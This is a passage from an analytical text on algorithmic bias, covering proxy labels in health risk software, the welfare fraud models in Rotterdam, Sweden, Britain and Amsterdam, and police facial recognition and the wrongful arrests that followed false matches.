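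The disparity arose because the software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination between patients and doctors.

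Suppose, for example, that each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a White patient's costs and $1,600 to a Black patient's, and the program admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. A White patient then needs four conditions to qualify, and a Black patient needs five. A perfect predictor of cost would produce the same result, so more data or a better model would not help.

Cost is a proxy label here, a recorded quantity that a system predicts in place of what its users care about. A system can predict the proxy accurately and still be wrong about what the proxy stands for. As with arrests in the COMPAS dispute, checking calibration against the proxy won't detect this error. Hiring software that predicts supervisors' ratings has the same weakness if the supervisors are biased.

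### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
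| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could defend any of these labels, and each model was reasonably good at finding patients who were high on the other two measures. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those with the highest scores. In a simulation that filled the same number of places as the hospital had, choosing patients by predicted cost would have made the program 17.2% Black, compared with 29.2% if they were chosen by predicted illness.

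The paper's best-known figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a different calculation, in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result measures the size of the disparity, but a hospital should not expect a new label to produce as large a change.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing the label with an index that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Few audits give such strong evidence about a cause, because changing only the label removed most of the gap. The best label is still debatable. Hospitals want to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and a count of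 chronic conditions is also a proxy for that, though probably a closer one than cost.

### Fraud that nobody looked for

The hospital had health records for everyone, including patients with low scores, but a welfare agency usually learns whether a claim is wrong only if somebody investigates it. Earlier decisions about which claims to investigate therefore determine which cases have a recorded answer, which is known as the selective labels problem.

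Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 claims, 10% of which are wrong. Investigators check 2,000 claims at random in the first neighbourhood and 500 in the second. They find 200 and 50 wrong ones, which leaves 800 and 950 undetected. If developers treat every unchecked claim as correct, the records show error rates of 2% and 0.5%. As with unequal policing, a model trained on these records will give higher risk scores in the first neighbourhood. Investigators will then go there more often, and their findings will become the next year's training data.

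Using only the checked claims would fix this example, because both neighbourhoods would show a rate of 10%. It would not work if investigators had chosen people from each group in a different way. For instance, if they found women mainly through tip-offs and men mainly through routine checks, and tip-offs were more often right, the records would make women look more dishonest. The dependable remedy is to investigate a random sample of claims, whatever their scores.

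### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking benefit rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year on average. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, which used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, languages and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance.

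The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired published an investigation of the model in 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city gave the journalists the model file and its code but refused to release the training data. The journalists then found that data in the code behind some charts the city had sent them.

The auditors did not get the results of past investigations, so they could not compare groups at the same score. For each characteristic they tested, they scored everyone in the training data twice, changing only that characteristic. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the high-risk range, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. These figures show what raised the score, but not whether the model made more errors about women or migrants, because the groups might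 also have differed in how often they broke the rules.

The training data were also unrepresentative, which is another reason to distrust the scores. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Age affected the score more than any other characteristic, and younger people had higher scores. The model therefore gave some of its highest scores to people in an age group that its training data barely covered.

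According to internal documents, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks find a broken rule 21% of the time, checks on people the model selected would probably find one about 32% of the time, so roughly two in three selections would have been false positives. Rotterdam accepted the journalists' overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. The city had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors had warned that some of the data could bias the results and that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them.

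### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Rotterdam's model was separate from the childcare benefits affair, a national scandal that broke in 2019. Dutch tax officials had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small mistakes. According to Braun and colleagues, officials used a machine learning model, among other methods, to choose whom to investigate, but how much it contributed remains unclear. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the model for using information such as whether a claimant was a Dutch national.

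The model could put a family under investigation, but it did not set the penalty. Officials demanded that parents repay a whole year's allowance over minor errors, based on a strict reading of the law that the Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Equal error rates for Dutch and foreign parents would have spread these demands more evenly but would not have reduced any of them. A milder law would have reduced the harm from every false positive, whether a model or an official had chosen the family.

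### Sweden's random sample

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to choose which claims for temporary parental allowance to investigate. The allowance pays parents who stay home with a sick child. For three years the agency refused journalists' requests for data, including requests for figures it had already published. The journalists eventually got a dataset from the agency's supervisory body. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes this dataset, which covers 6,129 investigations, all from 2017. The model selected 5,082 of the claimants, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random.

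The random cases made it possible to estimate false positive rates for all 977,730 applicants. Men made up 43.94% of the random cases, which implies about 430,000 male applicants. The share of men's random cases without a mistake is used to estimate how many of these applicants had made none, and that number is the denominator of the men's false positive rate. A 2 in the table means that the first group's figure is twice the second's.

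| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | about 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The case is clearest for women. They made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, but the model selected them more often, and its selections were less often correct for them. The sample is small enough that it could have missed a difference of about five percentage points between the sexes' mistake rates, but even that would be much smaller than the gap in selection. For the other three groups, the measures conflict as they did for COMPAS. People with a foreign background who had made no mistake were more likely to face an investigation, but the model's selections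 were also more often correct for them. The model selected only about 0.5% of applicants, so even the higher false positive rates are small.

The agency's own fairness test was very lenient. A group failed the first step only if its share of the selected cases was at least double or at most half its share of the random ones, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men could make up 44% of the random cases and just over 22% of the selected ones and still pass, even though about three and a half times as many women as men would be selected. Groups that passed this step skipped the second, which checked how often the selections were correct.

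The agency's estimate of fraud also relied on a proxy label. It counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, although its caseworkers had not checked whether the parent intended to cheat. Under this rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. With a cut-off of four days, just over 6% would have.

Amnesty International (2024), which had helped review the analysis, called on Sweden to stop using the system. The agency later discontinued the model after the country's data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The published figures are from 2017, and the agency would not release newer ones, so they don't show how large the gaps were when the model was discontinued.

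### The British advances model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to check requests for advance payments from people who have claimed the benefit Universal Credit. An internal analysis from February 2024 found significant differences in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it examined. Campaigners obtained the analysis under freedom of information law, and Computer Weekly reported the findings. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Members of Parliament concluded DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and that the department agreed to publish its analyses.

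DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025. It compares other age groups with people aged 35 to 44, and non-UK nationals with UK nationals. For each group, it reports how often the model referred requests to staff and how often staff then refused payment, which DWP counts as a correct referral.

| Group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
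|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model referred the youngest claimants more often, and their requests were also refused more often, so the higher referral rate may reflect a real difference in risk. It also referred people aged 55 to 65 more often, but their requests were refused less often. The share of their requests that the model referred needlessly was more than 2.8 times the share for the comparison group. For non-UK nationals, this share was about 2.3 times that for UK nationals, although referrals were about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

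DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", but promised to retrain the model because of the results for age and nationality. The National Audit Office had already reported some evidence of bias towards older claimants, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. DWP could not test for race or sex because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions.

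In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry without further action. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that classified information from DWP satisfied the IMA that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. But other details of a claim can differ by nationality, so a model can produce unequal referrals without using nationality, just as the American health software produced unequal results by race without using race. The difference in referrals shown in the table exists whichever details caused it.

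The model's benefits also look modest. DWP calculates that the requests it refers are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as randomly sampled ones. But Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. Schofield also wrote that DWP had no formal program of random checks to measure exactly how many requests were fraudulent.

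In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the results were by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) was that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures by group. The word "directly" matters because the advances model refers requests to staff for review. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to help choose which existing claims to review.

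### Whether human review removes the harm

DWP and the Swedish agency both stress that a person makes every final decision. The Swedish agency also argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them. It had created a procedure to ensure equal treatment, but did not explain why one was needed if the selection caused no disadvantage.

An investigation can do harm even if it finds nothing. In Rotterdam, some investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes during home visits. But critics can also exaggerate what a score does. Rotterdam scored about 30,000 people and investigated about 1,000 a year because of their scores, yet Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, wrote that the city used its algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people.

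DWP has the best evidence for its defence. Its staff review a mixture of high-risk requests and control cases without seeing a score or knowing that the model referred a case, so the score can't influence their decisions. The median delay for high-risk requests they approved was one day. A needless referral therefore seems to do most people little harm, but the median does not show the longest waits, and it excludes legitimate claimants whom staff wrongly refused.

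Obermeyer and colleagues could test whether reviewers correct a biased score, because doctors helped decide who joined the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random from each band of scores, at the hospital's actual rate, would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Enrolling the sickest patients in each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, though administrative rules also affected who could join.

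Reviewers see only the cases that a system sends them. They can clear someone it wrongly flagged, but they can't help a sick patient whose score was too low for review, or notice a mistake in a claim that the system didn't flag.

### Whether scores are easier to audit than officials

Supporters of scoring can answer that the alternative is an official's judgment, which may be just as biased and harder to inspect. The Rotterdam experiment supports them, because the journalists could alter only a person's gender and see exactly how the score changed. Nobody can make a caseworker assess the same person twice with no memory of the first time. In the American case, the software had a definite label, so the researchers could find the cause of the disparity and remove most of it. An official may not know what led to a decision, and retraining thousands of officials is harder than changing a label.

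However, these advantages depend on someone doing the audit. Rotterdam's code included a test for whether the model selected some groups too often, but the city never ran it. France's social security agency never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam handed over a model with its code. DWP went to court to try to keep details of its model's data risks secret, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

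Agencies can also audit how caseworkers choose cases to investigate. The random sample that revealed the Swedish model's errors would have worked just as well for checking caseworkers' choices, since it shows how often each group makes mistakes when people aren't selected on suspicion. The case for scoring over caseworkers' discretion is therefore strongest where an agency keeps investigating a random sample and lets outsiders see the results by group.

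## Field trials, inspections and individual cases

Few agencies have opened a scoring system to outsiders as fully as Amsterdam. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports asked the city for the code and documents behind a welfare model that the city was developing. The city sent them immediately and later ran the journalists' tests on its own records. It also tried the model on real applicants before deciding whether to adopt it, so the model's errors in testing can be compared with its errors in use.

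### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each new welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to select the suspicious applications instead. It was supposed to send fewer people to investigators, with a higher share of their applications containing errors.

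Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city built a model to flag welfare applicants for investigation. Developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and the number of addresses they had on file, but not gender, nationality or age. Investigators had labelled more than half of the training cases "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

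The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. It decided that needless investigations should fall evenly across groups, so it measured wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in each group. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
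| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The pattern is the same as in the COMPAS dispute. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, but flags were also more often right for non-Dutch applicants. The figures imply that, by the city's labels, 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating.

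The city's chosen measure can hide a disparity when base rates differ this much. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, the city would have called that equal. But a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had nothing to investigate, so those people would have faced a 34% chance of a wrongful flag, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

In a first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do, and found that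 the caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

Developers then reweighted the training data. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones are labelled "investigation worthy". If each of those 60 counts as 0.83 and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups have a weighted total of about 50 such cases. Giving the remaining applicants the opposite weights keeps the group sizes equal. A model trained on the weighted records gains less from using facts that stand in for nationality.

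On the trial data, this made Western and non-Western applicants about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. However, the gap between groups in how often a flag was right grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents. It cited its bias analysis when it listed "equivalence" as an advantage of the new approach in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

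### The live pilot

The pilot ended in August 2023, after the model had scored nearly 1,600 applications. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps were the reverse of those in the first trial. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model sent more people to investigators than before and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing them.

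The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site for the city's research, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. It also found that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced caseworkers. If so, any comparison is with different applicants from an earlier period.

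The city has a point about the bias analysis. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of applicants, the same relative difference would be much less likely to arise by chance. Either way, a pilot of this size could not have established that the model was fair.

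Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold does not explain why the gaps reversed. The reweighting may have compensated for errors that the model made on the 2021 applicants but not on the 2023 ones. Schrouff and colleagues saw this happen when they moved a corrected model from general intensive care to cardiac units. The published totals are not enough to confirm this explanation for Amsterdam. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures when it reran the tests.

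Some critics had opposed the model regardless of its error rates. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's data. The city removed some variables the council had objected to, including age, but went ahead with the model. Hans de Zwart, an adviser on digital rights, warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect smaller groups, such as migrant women. The pilot did not settle whether he was right, because its 1,600 applications included too few people from most such groups.

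The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this left the existing bias in place. His objection is a fair criticism of what the city did next, but not of its decision to stop, because the pilot had produced no good evidence that the model would do better.

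### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An accurate model can also be hard to use. In 2018 and 2019, Google researchers watched nurses use the company's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy at 11 clinics in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the results. Nurses already photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. The system could give an answer in minutes.

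The developers had designed the system to reject eye photographs that were too poor to read reliably. It rejected about 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months. Most clinics had no room they could darken properly, so pupils stayed small and pictures came out dim. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another hospital, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph. For some, this meant a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

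None of this would lower the system's score on a test set of readable photographs. The model could still do its task well. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, later tested it on 7,651 Thai patients and found that it caught about 91% of cases that threatened sight. The clinic findings date from 2018, and a current system may tolerate worse pictures. But a test that leaves out unreadable images still doesn't show how many of a clinic's patients will get no result, and that number is likely to be highest where equipment and rooms are poorest.

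### The inspection of retrospective searches

British police use face recognition in three ways, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*. They search for a face from a crime scene picture after the event (retrospective search), scan passers-by live for people on a watchlist, and photograph people in the street to check who they are. The National Physical Laboratory found that false positives in retrospective search differed widely between ethnic groups.

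Officials did not think those gaps had harmed anyone. The *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* records that police were confident their training and working practices protected the public. The police commissioners' association said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but put this down more to luck than to design (APCC, 2025). The government asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to check.

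Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the main findings of the inspectorate's November 2026 report. Some investigators did not know that a search result was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting. Some did too little to corroborate a possible match, and in a few cases officers relied on one so heavily that they acted inappropriately. Other users uploaded blurred photographs or pictures of several faces. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

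These findings undermine the official defence, since the safeguards meant to compensate for a biased algorithm sometimes failed. A poor photograph can make the software's list less reliable, and an investigator who treats the list as evidence is less likely to discover a mistake in it. However, the inspectors said there were few cases of over-reliance, and the quoted passages don't include the number of innocent people police questioned or arrested.

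Police ran 291,341 facial recognition searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. A search can return a face whether or not the wanted person is in the database, so the 74% is not a success rate.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* comes closer to giving a success rate. It counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, or 2%, with 57 from the Police National Database and 24 from a database of child abuse images. Scottish police may search for different kinds of people and use worse pictures, so it would be wrong to apply the 2% to England and Wales. But the figure is a reason to ask English forces how many of their 216,000 searches found the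 right person.

Other inspections have also found the weakest controls in retrospective search. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, audited five police forces and found that they complied with its rules better for live scanning than for retrospective search. But Essex Police paused live scanning over possible risks of inaccuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

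### Whom officers choose to scan

An algorithm with equal error rates across groups can still burden one group more if police scan its members more often. A person's chance of a false match is roughly the chance that police scan them multiplied by the chance that the scan goes wrong, and better software can reduce only the second. If officers scan one group four times as often and the software's false match rate is three times as high for that group, its members face twelve times the risk.

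According to figures released by South Wales Police, its officers used a phone app to scan the faces of 257 adults and 14 children in 2025. Two of the children were under ten. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that 24% of the people scanned were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the area's population. A person from an ethnic minority was therefore about four times as likely as a white person to be scanned.

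The area's population may be the wrong comparison, because police don't meet a random sample of residents. Ethnic minorities make up 11% of people arrested in the area, and measured against arrests, the ratio falls to about two and a half. If the expected share were 11%, a share of 24% in 271 scans would almost never occur by chance. Arrests also depend on police decisions, so even if the gap had disappeared on this measure, it could still have been unfair.

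The best comparison group would be everyone whose identity an officer had reason to doubt, since the app is useful in those cases, but nobody records who they are. More than half of the scans involved someone suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. Officers made other scans because they feared for a person's safety, and about once a fortnight they scanned someone who had died. If many of the scans were of visitors without documents, part of the gap may have an innocent explanation.

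When the app found a match, officers made an arrest in 48% of cases and took no further action in a third. The reported figures don't divide these outcomes by ethnicity. If matches for ethnic minorities led to action much less often, this would suggest that officers were scanning people from those groups on weaker grounds, although the comparison is open to the infra-marginality problem described earlier. The force accepted that the data "raise concerns about disproportionality" and is reviewing its approach, but noted that the number of scans was small. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had made the same complaint about data from an earlier trial.

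### The Western Australian trial

Police in Western Australia parked marked vans with live facial recognition cameras at 43 locations between June and October 2026. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. Police made 122 arrests and identified 146 registered sex offenders. The final face count replaces an interim figure of 905,117.

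The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, which is nine false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation, but the arithmetic is right. The result is close to a false positive rate, because almost nobody who walked past was on the watchlist. It measures a passer-by's chance of triggering a false alert. An officer looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. This was about 97%, since nine of the 292 alerts were wrong. That is still a good result, and it would be a better figure for the force to publicise than 0.00065%.

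The short watchlist helped limit false alerts. It held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. If the software compared every face with the whole list, it made about 5.5 billion comparisons, with one false alert for every 600 million or so. At the same rate per comparison, about 3% of searches of the 19 million images in Britain's Police National Database would return a wrong face. The real figure would probably be higher, since pictures from crime scenes are often worse and police may use a looser threshold. The Perth street trial's success is therefore weak evidence about searches that start from a CCTV still.

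Location also matters. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras raised one alert per about 15,000 faces, compared with one per about 4,200 elsewhere. People on the watchlist were presumably rarer in the Show's crowd. If the risk of a false alert was the same for every passer-by, roughly one in ten alerts there would have been wrong.

The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) names NEC as the supplier. The force's page gives no results by ethnicity, and nine errors would be too few to compare groups anyway. It cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory and NIST that found little variation between groups under controlled conditions. The laboratory's British volunteers were Asian, Black and white, so its tests did not measure accuracy for Aboriginal Australians. The force is now evaluating the trial internally and could at least report the ethnicity of the people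 police stopped.

### Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one store they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

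The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid describes both problems that the South Wales figures separate. False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones, and Rite Aid had also put the system in those areas more often. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas.

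Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and did not track false matches afterwards. Many pictures on its watchlist came from security cameras or employees' phones. In one five-day period, one person's entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Los Angeles. Nobody could have visited all those stores in that time, so most of the alerts had to be wrong, but each store's staff saw only their own. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had run a limited pilot, but it accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security.

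### People arrested after a false match

The best-known American cases began in Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a dim surveillance picture had returned his old driving licence photograph. Police had then shown a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams despite having seen the theft only on video. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

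Three years later Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking. The software had matched a picture from the investigation to an eight-year-old mugshot, and the victim chose her from a photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the robber as pregnant. Police held her for about 11 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

Christopher Gatlin spent more than 16 months in jail after police in St. Louis used facial recognition to look for the men who had attacked a security guard on a train platform. They searched with a blurred picture of someone whose hood and surgical mask hid part of his face. The guard had a brain injury and remembered little of the attack. A detective prompted him as he looked at photographs, and he settled on Gatlin.

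Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail after a search linked her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee, more than a thousand miles away. Investigators could have asked for those records before seeking her arrest.

Bot Mutiny reports a similar case in Britain, where police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, in February 2026 for a burglary in a city he had never visited. The software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. About two months earlier, the police commissioners had said they knew of no harm to an individual.

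In all these cases the software suggested the wrong person, but people made the arrests, and in most of them a routine check would have cleared the suspect. MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025) examined records from 23 American police departments for *Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation, and found that 15 had arrested people after a face match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime.

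Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, argues that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate. The arrests alone don't establish this claim, since a rule requiring independent evidence might have prevented most of them. Detroit adopted such a rule when it settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. The South Wales figures support the argument better, because perfect accuracy would not change whom officers choose to scan.

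### Why human checking often fails

Police forces respond to concerns about false matches by saying that a person reviews every result. This review is difficult because the software searches millions of faces for the ones most like the picture, so even its wrong matches are lookalikes. If one person in a million resembles a suspect closely enough to fool a careful observer, a database of ten million people contains about ten such lookalikes. They will be near the top of the list whether or not the suspect is in the database.

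People are also bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave volunteers a photograph and a list of candidates from software used to check passport applications. The volunteers were wrong about half the time. Passport officers who used the software daily did no better, but specially trained examiners had an error rate about 20 percentage points lower. Specialist training therefore helps, but experience alone may not. The test used passport-style photographs, which are much clearer than most surveillance pictures.

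In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. People were more inclined to see a match when a label said that a computer had matched the pair. Knowing that an algorithm chose a face may influence a reviewer in the same way.

A detective who treats a facial recognition match and a later photo line-up as two independent pieces of evidence is counting the same resemblance twice. A line-up normally tests whether a witness recognises a suspect whom police found by other means, such as a fingerprint or a car registration. If the software found the suspect, that person is in the line-up because they look like the offender, and an honest witness may well pick them, as happened in Woodruff's case. The contractor in Williams's case was relying only on the surveillance video, so his choice added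 almost nothing to the software's match.

Useful checks draw on something other than the face, such as phone location, bank records, an alibi or the fact that a suspect is heavily pregnant. These checks take time, and investigators have little reason to do them if they believe the software has already identified the culprit. The British inspectors' finding that some investigators mistook search results for evidence is therefore more worrying than any single poor comparison.

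### How often it happens

By March 2026, reporters and civil liberties groups had documented at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States in which police had relied on a false face match. Most of the people arrested were Black. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because the United States has no national count of face recognition searches or of the arrests that follow.

The count of nine is also a minimum. A case becomes known only if the person learns that police used face recognition, proves their innocence and finds an interested lawyer or reporter. Some police reports don't mention the search. A person who accepts a plea bargain to get out of jail may never appear in the count. Gatlin and Lipps had to prove their innocence from jail, and others may have tried and failed.

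The race of the people wrongly arrested after facial recognition searches does not by itself show that the algorithms were to blame. Black people could also be overrepresented if police searched for Black suspects more often or if Black people made up more of the mugshot databases. NIST's tests make higher false match rates a plausible part of the explanation, but working out how much they contributed would require records of the searches that did not lead to wrongful arrests. A fair comparison would also need the number of wrongful arrests caused by ordinary eyewitness mistakes.

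Records in England and Wales include a count of searches, but no count of the innocent people police pursued because of them. The inspectors could not have worked out that number from the files because, according to CaraComp's account of their report, police don't always log their searches. To find out, a force would have to record each search, the face an investigator followed up, that person's ethnicity, and whether later evidence confirmed the match or ruled it out.

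## Arguments over whether a system can be neutral

Complete records of police searches would show how often false matches lead officers to innocent people, but they would not settle whether face recognition software is neutral. Supporters and critics of a system often disagree about that word because they use it in different senses:

- The system takes no account of which groups people belong to.
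- It has equal error rates across groups.
- It serves no one's particular interest.
- It takes no side on contested values.

Suppose a bank's software blocks every card payment of more than £200 made abroad. It has no data on where customers were born. But customers born abroad travel more often to see relatives, so the software blocks 5% of their honest payments, compared with 1% for other customers. The bank could bring both rates to 1% by raising the limit to £600 for customers born abroad. The software could then allow one customer's payment for a plane ticket and block another's for the same ticket at the same desk, because of where they were born.

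Both versions favour the bank if it has to refund stolen money but doesn't have to compensate customers whose payments it wrongly blocks. A public body with no money at stake could run the software instead. It would still have to decide how many honest travellers it may strand to stop one theft, and people disagree about that.

A claim that a system is neutral can be true in one sense and still mislead someone who understands neutrality differently. For example, Britain's model for checking benefit advances referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although a watchdog was satisfied that the model did not use nationality as a risk factor.

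### Inductive risk

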